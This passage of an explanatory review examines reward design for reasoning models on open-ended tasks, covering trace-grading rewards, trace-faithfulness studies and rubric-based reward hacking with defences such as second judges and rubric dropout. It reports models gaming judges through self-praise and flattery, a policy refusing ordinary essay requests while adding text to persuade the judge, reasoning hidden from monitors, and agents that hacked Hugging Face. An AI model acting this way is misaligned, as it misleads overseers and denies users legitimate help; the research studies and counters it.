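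If the thread beats the reference, the total is $0.25+0.25=0.5$. If it loses, the total is 0, no matter how good the reflections were. Liu and colleagues added this rule so that a model could not earn reward for tidy reasoning that leads to a poor response.

The rule does not apply to ties, and the process reward carries three times the weight of the response reward. This has some odd consequences:

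| Reflections | Response wins | Response ties | Response loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three good | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0 |
| Two good, one bad | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0 |
| One good, two bad | 0 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Three bad | −0.50 | −0.625 | 0 |

A thread that ties with the reference after three good reflections gets a higher reward than one that beats it after a single bad reflection. A winning thread with three bad reflections gets a lower reward than a losing thread, so the update can push the model away from its best response because of the trace before it. This is probably uncommon, because most reflections already pass all three questions when reinforcement learning begins.

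The results for Qwen3-8B, with thinking on throughout, were:

| Training | WritingBench | Research reports: key points covered (%) | Research reports: key points contradicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.84 | 63.78 | 2.62 |
| SFT on R2-Write traces | 80.71 | 70.05 | 2.33 |
| SFT, then response reward | 82.22 | 71.63 | 2.24 |
| SFT, then response and process rewards | 83.80 | 72.50 | 2.10 |

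Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 8.9 of the 12 points gained on WritingBench. The response reward adds 1.5 points and the process reward another 1.6. Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for these scores, so the two reward gains are less certain than the gain from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning took 40 GPU hours, compared with 580 for reinforcement learning.

The form of the response reward made a bigger difference than the process reward. In separate runs from the untrained model, training with a judge that rated each response on its own raised the WritingBench score to 73.42, while training with one that compared each response with a reference raised it to 78.42.

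Traces were about 20% shorter with the process reward than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The formula encourages shorter traces because $R_p$ is an average. A trace with one good reflection already gets the maximum score, and each needless reflection lowers the score.

It also improved the reflections, as measured by the same three questions. On WritingBench, their average score was 0.586 after fine-tuning, 0.660 with the response reward and 0.805 with the process reward. The scale runs from −1 to 1, so about 79%, 83% and 90% of reflections passed. The rise to 90% is unsurprising, since training rewarded this measure. The rise from 79% to 83% is more interesting, because the response reward did not depend on the reflections.

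It is unclear whether the extra 1.6 points come from grading the trace. Two of the three questions are partly about the response, since a fix must suit the rubric and appear in the final text. The process reward therefore gives the model more detailed information about the response than a win, tie or loss does. A response reward with partial credit for the same rubric items might have worked just as well, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

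The same judge model supplies both rewards, so any bias it has toward extra detail would affect both. Three experts agreed with 90% of the rubric scores that models gave to 100 responses. However, they were reviewing scores that the models had already explained, and they did not check the verdicts on reflections.

### Rewarding the structure of a trace

In March 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, proposed a reward that needs no judge, reference answer or preference data. It measures how a trace is organised and takes no account of whether anything in it is right:

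1. Split the trace into steps of about a sentence each, and convert each step into a vector with an embedding model, which places similar texts close together.
2. Group the vectors into clusters. Each cluster is supposed to represent one function in the reasoning, such as planning or checking.
3. Link two clusters whenever a step from one comes directly after a step from the other.
4. Score the resulting network with

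$$\text{SR}=\frac{C}{2}+\frac{1}{1+L}.$$

The clustering coefficient $C$ is the share of a cluster's pairs of neighbours that are linked to each other, averaged over all clusters with at least two neighbours. $L$ is the average number of links on the shortest path between two clusters. Earlier studies of reasoning traces found that high clustering and short paths tend to go with correct answers.

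Suppose the model plans, drafts, checks and repairs the library thread, in that order. The trace's four clusters form a chain, with $C=0$ and $L\approx1.67$, so the score is 0.375. If the model instead returns to the plan after checking, then checks again before the repair, it could still write the same six tweets. But the added link between planning and checking raises $C$ to about 0.78, lowers $L$ to about 1.33 and more than doubles the score, to 0.82.

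Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 3,294 open-ended prompts with this as the only reward. PPO raised its WildBench score from 29.91 to 40.26, while DPO with preference labels reached only 30.34. The gains from PPO were largest for code (15.3 points) and mathematics (11.4), and smaller for planning (9.6), creative writing (6.0) and information and advice (4.8).

The size of the gain depends heavily on the judge. The 10-point rise is based on GPT-4o's scores, but when Wang and colleagues had two newer models score the same responses, the gain was only 4.9 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and 4.4 with Claude Sonnet 5. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate rose from 24.0% to 30.4%. Each result comes from a single training run, but scores rose across judges and benchmarks, so some improvement is likely.

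It may seem strange that a reward which ignores the response can improve it. For a given trace, every possible response earns the same reward, so the expected update to the response tokens is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\text{SR}(z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)\big]=0.$$

Any improvement must therefore come from the changed traces or from side effects on the weights that the trace and the response share. If better organisation were the only thing that changed, SARL would be good evidence that traces affect open-ended responses.

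But outputs also got shorter, from 2,678 to 2,303 tokens on WildBench, and a limit on output length may have magnified the gains. Wang and colleagues report 31.7% for the untrained Qwen3-8B on AIME 25, while Liu and colleagues got 67.3% from the same model with thinking on and up to 32,000 tokens of output. In the SARL tests, Qwen3-4B's outputs on AIME 25 averaged 7,728 tokens, close to the limit of 8,192 used in training. Many were probably cut off before reaching an answer, so shorter traces would raise accuracy simply by letting more outputs finish. The same effect could explain part of the WildBench gain, especially in code and mathematics, where traces tend to be long.

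At best, the structure reward can detect a trace that repeats one kind of step or moves on without returning to earlier ideas. It can't detect a false check, a plan for the wrong request or a repair that never reaches the response. A short loop of planning, drafting, checking and planning again forms a triangle, which gets the maximum score of 1 whatever the steps contain. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models could exploit the reward. The most obvious exploit is to link every cluster to every other, but they found this in only 0.14% of the trained model's AIME traces.

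### Whether the response depends on the trace

Two experiments described earlier suggest that traces matter for open-ended requests. Cutting RLMT's plans short lowered its chat scores, and a frozen model wrote better chapters from a trained model's plans. Other studies have tested the connection between trace and answer more directly, mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check, and found that it is often weak.

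In April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, examined what RLVR does to traces. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties before and after training. The first, causal importance, compares the probability of the model's answer after the first $k$ tokens of the trace, $p_k$, with its probability after the whole trace, $p_T$:

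$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(p_k,\,p_T\big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. If the model stays 90% sure of its answer from before the first word to the end of the trace, every term is zero. A point where it is only 10% sure contributes about 0.37. The second property, sufficiency, is whether another model predicts the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together, after any statement of the answer is deleted from the trace.

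Accuracy improved with training, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had largely settled on its answer before the trace began. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended low, the direct model was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the others, the thinking model led by 18 points. RLVR can therefore teach a model to solve a puzzle and write a trace without making the trace useful.

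This measure would not work on the library thread. The probability of any particular 200-token response is close to zero with or without a trace, so the divergence would be close to zero too, even if the trace had shaped every tweet. A test for open-ended requests would have to compare features of the responses, such as their openings or the order of their points.

Senthil Kumar's study of IFEval came somewhat closer to such requests. He used a model trained for search to measure how relevant each passage of a trace was to a constraint, and took the highest score. The correlation between relevance and compliance was only 0.02 for constraints that require planning, −0.05 for constraints on exact form, and 0.15 for the rest. A correlation of 0.15 would explain about 2% of the variation in compliance.

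A model can therefore write at length about a rule in its trace and then break it in its response. Among the planning constraints, relevance was highest in the 39 cases where thinking turned a pass into a failure. The discussion could still help despite the weak correlations, because a model may write more about the rules it finds difficult, which would hide a benefit. The result also depends on the measure, since a simpler one gave a correlation of 0.21 for exact-form constraints.

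*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, June 2026) examined whether traces affect a model's decision to refuse a request. The researchers gave four open-weight models about 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,900 harmless ones. A simple classifier predicted the eventual decision from the model's internal state at the first token of the trace. Given one prompt that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, it ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first word itself predicted the decision poorly, so the information was in the internal state.

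The researchers also cut traces off at various points and sampled several responses from each point. After the first fifth of a trace, responses nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Between 15% and 34% of traces appeared to switch direction at least once, for example from reasons for refusing to reasons for complying. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 responses from before and after each change, and found no statistically significant effect on the decision in 71% to 92% of cases. Most of these changes came when the outcome was already nearly certain. The changes that did have an effect nearly always moved the decision in the direction the text suggested.

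Many of these prompts are open-ended, but the study measures only a yes-or-no decision. A model could decide to help before it starts its trace and still use the trace to work out what to write. Deciding early is also fine when the request is clearly harmless. More troubling, thinking did not make any of the four models better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones, and mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

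In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (October 2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics with thinking switched off. Accuracy still rose. Qwen3-8B went from 17% to 43% on 90 AIME problems. At first sight, this suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't need a trace.

But the model had started to reason in its response. Average length rose from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" became ten times as common. To test whether this explained the gain, Zhu and colleagues identified the part of the model's activations that differs most between its two modes. Resetting only that part to its values in the original model removed 75% of the gain, and putting the trained model's values into the original model transferred half of it. These percentages are rough because each problem was sampled twice, but the training had mostly brought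 back the reasoning that the switch was meant to turn off.

Training can therefore increase the visible reasoning that already distorts comparisons between a model's two modes. This problem is less likely to affect the comparisons in RLMT, because their starting models had no built-in thinking mode for training to restore.

| Study | Task | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Puzzles with checkable answers | Probability of the answer as the trace grows |
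| Senthil Kumar | Writing requests with checkable constraints | Whether the response meets each constraint |
| Ri and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests, many open-ended | Whether the model refuses |
| Zhu and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Correct answers with thinking off |

These studies show that a response may not follow from the trace before it, even when the trace looks careful. None of them measures whether a trace improves the quality of an open-ended response.

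### The case for grading traces

The strongest practical argument for grading traces is that rewarding the whole output for its answer alone reinforces wrong steps when the answer is correct and discourages correct steps when the answer is wrong. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how common such steps were in 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems by Qwen3-8B. They found that 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions with a correct answer, and 49.9% were correct in solutions with a wrong answer.

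Their remedy ties each rubric criterion to the step it concerns and compares that step with the same step in the model's other attempts. Only the tokens of that step receive the resulting reward. Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 3.6 points higher with this method than with a rubric score for the whole response. On AIME 2025, the share of outputs with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. The model ran with thinking off, so the steps were in its visible response, but the method could also apply to a trace.

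The method would be harder to apply to writing because it relies on numbered steps and on a judge that can determine whether each one is correct. The third step of one plan for the library thread may have nothing in common with the third step of another, and a decision to open with a joke is neither correct nor incorrect.

Grading can also make a response depend more on its trace, at least for puzzles, and so can fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues added a reward for either the trace's causal importance or its sufficiency to the usual reward for a correct answer. Rewarding one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. Fine-tuning on only 64 traces from a stronger model before RLVR also substantially raised both measures on eight tasks where they had been close to zero.

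### The case against

A process reward depends on how well its judge scores traces, and judges have done this poorly outside mathematics. RLMT did worse when its reward model scored the trace as well as the response. R2-Write avoids some of this difficulty by using narrow questions to judge each reflection, but a trace can help in ways that no such question covers.

A trace may not need to make sense to a reader to be useful. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems where a program can check every step of a trace. In one experiment, they shuffled the words in the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace. On problems with 15 operations, none of the resulting model's traces was valid, but it still answered 75% correctly, compared with 25% for a model trained without traces. A reward for valid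 steps would have penalised all of these invalid traces, although they clearly helped.

Rewarding outward signs of good reasoning can also lead a model to produce more of those signs. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, the rubric for the whole response gave credit for visible self-correction, and 48.1% of the trained model's outputs on AIME 2025 got caught in loops of rewriting and rechecking. Step-by-step rewards reduced this to 26.5%.

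Ri and colleagues found a similar problem with safety. One of the training methods they tested, RAPO, favours traces whose amount of safety analysis suits the risk of the request, but it did not make models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It reduced Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 34.7%, while raising its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 35.0%. On Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, it increased both kinds of error.

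### What graded traces tell human readers

Another objection concerns people who read traces to find out what a model is doing. Puduppully and colleagues cite METR's investigation of AI agents that hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, read the agents' raw traces and reported that the agents had coordinated and recruited one another into risky experiments. Such an investigation depends on models writing openly about what they are doing.

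Grading traces could make them less informative. Suppose a judge lowers the reward whenever a trace mentions inventing a quotation for a newspaper article. The model can raise its reward by no longer inventing quotations, or by still inventing them but leaving that out of the trace. A judge that can't recognise an invented quotation in the article will reward both changes equally. If the model learns to leave it out, its traces will look better to a human reader but reveal less about how it wrote the article.

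None of the studies above tests whether this happens. R2-Write and SARL report how grading traces affects scores, but not whether a reader can still use the traces to catch misbehaviour. Yu and colleagues found that their graded traces became more informative, but only about the answer to a puzzle. A model gains nothing by hiding that answer, so the result is weak evidence about whether traces would reveal conduct that a judge would punish.

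Leaving traces ungraded does not make them reliable either. The models in Ri and colleagues' study often wrote as if they were still weighing a decision that was already almost settled. Puduppully and colleagues trained another small model only on valid traces, with no reward for hiding anything. On problems much harder than those in training, 31.6% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace. In just over half of these traces, a reader could have spotted an error only by comparing the trace with the problem.

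The danger also depends on what the reward measures. R2-Write checks whether the response carries out a planned fix, which gives the model a reason to do what it wrote and should help a reader. Rewarding approved thoughts or penalizing forbidden ones instead encourages the model to write whatever the judge will score well. DeepSeek-R1's safety reward covers the trace as well as the response. This protects anyone who sees the trace, but it may teach the model to leave out what a safety investigator would most want to read.

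## How models exploit imperfect rewards

A model that leaves a forbidden thought out of its trace has raised its reward without behaving any better. This is reward hacking, and it can happen with any reward that only approximates what the developer wants. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe it with a simple model in which a judge's score has three parts:

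$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the response, $B$ is the judge's bias towards features such as length or flattery, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. Hacking occurs when training raises the average of $B$ while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls.

A policy can learn to exploit the reward's bias but not its noise. Suppose a library thread gains 0.2 whenever it includes a claim that it is engaging and complete. GRPO then makes such claims more common. Once every thread in a group includes one, the 0.2 cancels out of the advantages. The policy still keeps making the claim, because a thread without it would score below the rest.

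In practice nobody can observe $r_{\text{true}}$, so Wang and colleagues added a bias of known size to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on a rubric judge's score, adding 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a fixed structure, phrases of blessing, and phrases of self-praise. They tried each feature on instruction-following prompts and on medical ones. The model hacked the reward in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478.

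Hacking started earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good responses. For the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the researchers divided the odds that a successful response had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. In the medical runs, this ratio was 1.02 for blessings, which began rising sharply at step 68, and 0.57 for self-praise, which did so at step 460. Ordinary training reinforces whatever accompanies good responses, so the policy may produce such a feature more often and find the bonus sooner. Six runs are too few to be conclusive, but the order was the same in both datasets.

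The self-praise bonus clearly hurt performance on IFBench. After training on instruction-following prompts, the model with the bonus scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for the same training without it and 31.7 for the untrained model. On Arena-Hard, however, the model with the bonus scored 10.5 and the one trained without it scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gave higher scores to responses with these habits.

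### Whether thinking makes it worse

To compare thinking and direct models, Bhaskar and colleagues trained the two warm-started versions of Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that added 6.81 points, half a standard deviation, whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The table shows the share of outputs with the word.

| Training step | Direct (%) | Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 3 | 15 |
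| 70 | 19 | 96 |
| 100 | 95 | 96 |

The thinking model found the bonus about 30 steps sooner, but both models ended up using the word almost every time. RLMT's normal runs last 120 steps, so the difference would hardly matter unless a developer stopped training early.

The thinking model did not use the word more often than the direct model at the start. If the word were spread evenly over prompts, about 8% of the thinking model's groups of eight outputs would have contained it at first, compared with 22% of the direct model's. Bhaskar and colleagues do not explain why the thinking model was faster. Perhaps an enthusiastic tone in the trace makes the word more likely throughout the response. The test covers one word and one run of each model, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

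They also looked for habits that nobody had planted. On AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench prompts, they measured how the responses of the same two models changed during ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Change during training | Direct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Words per response | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Responses ending in engagement bait (percentage points) | +17.6 | +23.2 |
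| Responses containing self-praise (percentage points) | +11.4 | +21.7 |

Engagement bait here means a closing question that invites the user to continue, such as an offer to explain more. Response length grew equally in the thinking and direct models, so thinking did not make the model pad its responses more. The thinking model used fewer bullet points than the direct one, but its self-praise increased nearly twice as much. These counts do not measure how much the habits bothered anyone. In the blind ranking described earlier, readers still tended to prefer the thinking model.

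The runs with ArmoRM, the weakest of the three reward models, are more worrying. The next table shows both versions' scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Direct, before → after | Thinking, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 26.8 → 30.9 | 29.7 → 43.3 |
| WildBench | −10.6 → −10.2 | −1.6 → −5.9 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 75.2 → 71.2 | 75.1 → 63.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 59.7 → 58.9 | 61.1 → 54.6 |

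The thinking model gained far more than the direct model on AlpacaEval 2 and lost far more on everything else. With the stronger Skywork-V2 reward model, its creative-writing score rose to 80.4, only 1.8 points below the direct model's. One explanation for all these results is that a reasoning trace helps the policy raise whatever the reward measures, which is mostly quality when the reward model is good and largely bias when it is poor.

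Evidence from outside RLMT is limited. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought prompting in models fine-tuned on data that included some reward hacking. Prompting for reasoning strengthened the internal signals associated with hacking in some Llama and Falcon models, but the effect was weaker or reversed in Qwen. The comparison varied prompting after training, so it provides little evidence about how fast a thinking model learns to hack.

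### Rubrics that reward adding more

A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies it or because it leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses against the same rubrics.

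To track the judge's errors, a three-member panel checked the criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit, every 25 steps. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three members reject. If the policy gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science, so by the end most of the policy's apparent improvement was not real. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

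The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole (36%), inferred something the response never stated (35%), or accepted something merely related to the requirement (29%). For the library thread, it might give credit for "states the address and opening hours" when the thread has only the hours, or accept "open all week" as the hours. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

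The second failure remained even with the stronger judge. On medical questions, the panel compared the trained model's responses with the original model's. With the rubric in hand, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the ratings given without the rubric changed as follows:

| Quality | Change after training |
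|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the conflict to what the rubrics reward. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% rewarded getting facts right or leaving things out. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and omission criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. A rubric for the library thread could likewise award points for the hours, the address and a welcome to children, but deduct none for an invented opening concert.

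The 78.4% needs some care because the judges who had no rubric were still given a standard that counted against the trained model's habits. Their instructions asked them to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate response. This may have enlarged the gap, but a fall in factual correctness in medical advice is a loss under any standard. No people compared the responses. Mahmoud and colleagues also did not retrain with a rebalanced rubric, so the evidence for the explanation is only correlational.

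### Reasoning judges and misleading responses

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested this using a large reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for true quality. It trained Qwen3 judges to reproduce that model's scores from 0 to 9, then trained three small direct models against those judges for up to 1,200 steps.

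Policies learned to exploit ordinary judges, which give a score immediately. Most policies reached the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent it either, and neither did giving the judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b, although the rubrics improved the judge's accuracy.

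With reasoning judges, both scores kept rising. The scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. Judging by the scores alone, this looks like a success.

The Llama policy's high scores reflect output that misleads judges rather than better writing. The researchers read about 100 of its responses and found the same tactic throughout. The model declined an ordinary request, such as one for an essay on good habits, and added text aimed at the judge that presented the refusal as correct.

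The tactic still worked on gpt-oss-120b after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge on Arena-Hard, which explains how this policy came close to o3 in creative writing. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of responses, used a related tactic. It scored within two points of o3 on both parts of the benchmark, with 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The policies based on Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard, so the result also depends on the starting model.

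How a judge is trained seems to matter more than whether it reasons. The successful reasoning judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. When the researchers trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, the policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and fell as they had with ordinary judges. Yet the two kinds of four-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, at 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The imitating judges probably succeeded because they had also copied gpt-oss-120b's weak points, so responses that fooled them fooled gpt-oss-120b too. This may also help explain why thinking judges did badly in the creative-writing experiments by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, who trained them by reinforcement learning without such imitation.

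### Detecting it with a second judge

The usual check for reward exploitation is to have a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this every 20 steps on benchmarks outside the training data, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second judge. They did not use Claude for the reward because it costs 20 times as much per token.

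A rise in the first judge's scores while a second judge's fall suggests that the model is exploiting the reward. If the second judge were only stricter, its scores would be lower throughout but would still rise with the first judge's. On medical questions, Claude's score for a Qwen3-8B policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. By then the responses were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists.

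This check assumes that the second judge's own errors don't grow as the policy changes. The March 2026 study shows that they can. Its training judges and gpt-oss-120b come from different families, yet their scores rose together because the same tactic fooled both. A second judge that had no part in training the first should reduce the risk, but the tactic also fooled GPT-4.1, which met that condition. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence of quality unless someone also reads the responses, though divergence is still good evidence of hacking.

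A second judge is expensive, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs none. They put the rubric $C$ in the policy's prompt, sample responses $o$, and measure how much less probable those responses are without the rubric:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(o\mid x,C)}{|o|}\right]$$

If the average log-probability per token is −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, $\Delta$ is −0.3. As the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, $\Delta$ moves towards zero. In the runs with the weak judge, $\Delta$ stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score was still rising. A developer could therefore stop training when $\Delta$ stops improving. But $\Delta$ can't detect a quality that the rubric leaves out, because the rubric defines the target.

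Training logs can also reveal reward hacking. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads prompts, responses and scores from different stages of training and compares early responses with late ones to narrow down when a habit took hold. It found all six cases of hacking in their planted-bias runs, and its estimates of when they began were off by a combined 120 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately each missed three cases. A response that praises itself may look normal on its own, and only the comparison shows that nearly every response has begun to do it. Each run contained a single planted bias, so a mixture of subtler habits may be harder to spot.

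Reading a thinking model's trace doesn't always reveal whether it is exploiting the reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit hacking, which is visible in the trace, from implicit hacking, which is hidden behind plausible but invented reasoning. In a trace for the library thread, the model might explain at length why a warm, confident tone suits new readers, when it uses that tone because it raises the score.

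### Stronger graders

The most direct remedy is a better reward model or judge. In the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge cut the loss in overall quality, rated without a rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points on medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science questions. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept its gain to the end.

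Even in the science run with the stronger judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when no rubric was used, so the original was still better overall. A more accurate judge applies a rubric more faithfully but doesn't fill the gaps in it. Reward models also have gaps; in RLMT, the best reward model for chat led to the lowest score on factual knowledge.

### Dropping criteria at random

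Yang and colleagues keep the judge and the rubric but vary which criteria count toward the reward. At each training step, they remove a random fraction $f$ of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three. All responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

The idea is to make narrow shortcuts unreliable. Suppose one library thread beats its group by four points of weight on a single criterion, such as looking well organised, and another by one point on each of four criteria. With the full rubric, both lead by four points. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both lead by two points on average, but the first thread's lead is either four or nothing, while the second's usually stays between one and three. In general, the variance of a response's lead is

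$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $\delta_k$ is its lead over the group average on criterion $k$. That gives a variance of 4 for the first thread and 1 for the second. Noisier rewards should slow the learning of single-criterion tricks, though Yang and colleagues present this as intuition, not as an established cause.

The table shows Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600, when hacking was well under way.

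| Policy and questions | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout requires no extra judge calls and never lowered the score in these runs. In a wider test on medical questions, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none. Giving more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most also scored lower than ordinary training (27.0 compared with 28.2), perhaps because those are the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

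Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. On science questions, the 8B policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when dropout removed half the criteria. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have helped more, since it reached 67.5 on those questions, ten points above the later average with dropout. Finding the peak requires a second judge or some other check, so dropout is most useful to a developer who cannot tell when to stop.

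Overlapping criteria also weaken dropout. If two criteria both reward tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore group criteria with similar wording and drop each group together, which improved Claude's scores further in both subjects and at every model size. However, dropout cannot add a missing criterion, so a thread with an invented concert would still lose no points.

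### Repairing the rubric before training

RubricArmor, the method of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, looks for missing criteria in advance:

1. A language model writes a first rubric for the request.
2. An attacker model writes a bad response that meets every criterion, and names its flaw.
3. A judge confirms that the response gets full marks and that the flaw is real and serious.
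4. Another model revises the rubric so that the response loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria remain valid.
5. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row bring no change.

For the library thread, the attacker might include everything the rubric lists and add the invented concert. The repaired rubric would then require every event in the thread to come from the user's request.

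The repairs made rubrics better at picking the preferred response in a pair. Average accuracy over nine test sets rose from 70.1% for first-draft rubrics to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out a bad response, accuracy was just 71.7%. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain did not come from adding more criteria.

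The effect on trained policies was smaller. Yang and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 WildChat requests and tested them with corrections for length and style:

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2, first-draft rubric → repaired | Arena-Hard, first-draft rubric → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 18.2 → 24.3 | 28.1 → 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.2 → 33.6 | 54.1 → 56.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7 → 42.4 | 72.5 → 75.6 |

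RubricArmor ranked first among the rubric methods in 13 of 15 comparisons across all benchmarks and scoring methods. Its lead remained after correcting for response length and formatting, so these probably do not explain it. This is only indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because the experiments did not compare a training judge's scores with a stronger judge's during training. GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so the two may share biases.

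The attacker also has to anticipate which tactics the policy will learn. In the March 2026 study, the misleading tactic took hold only after hundreds of training steps, and instructions written specifically against it failed. RubricArmor also relies on a model to confirm each flaw, so the rubric will never account for a flaw that this model cannot detect.
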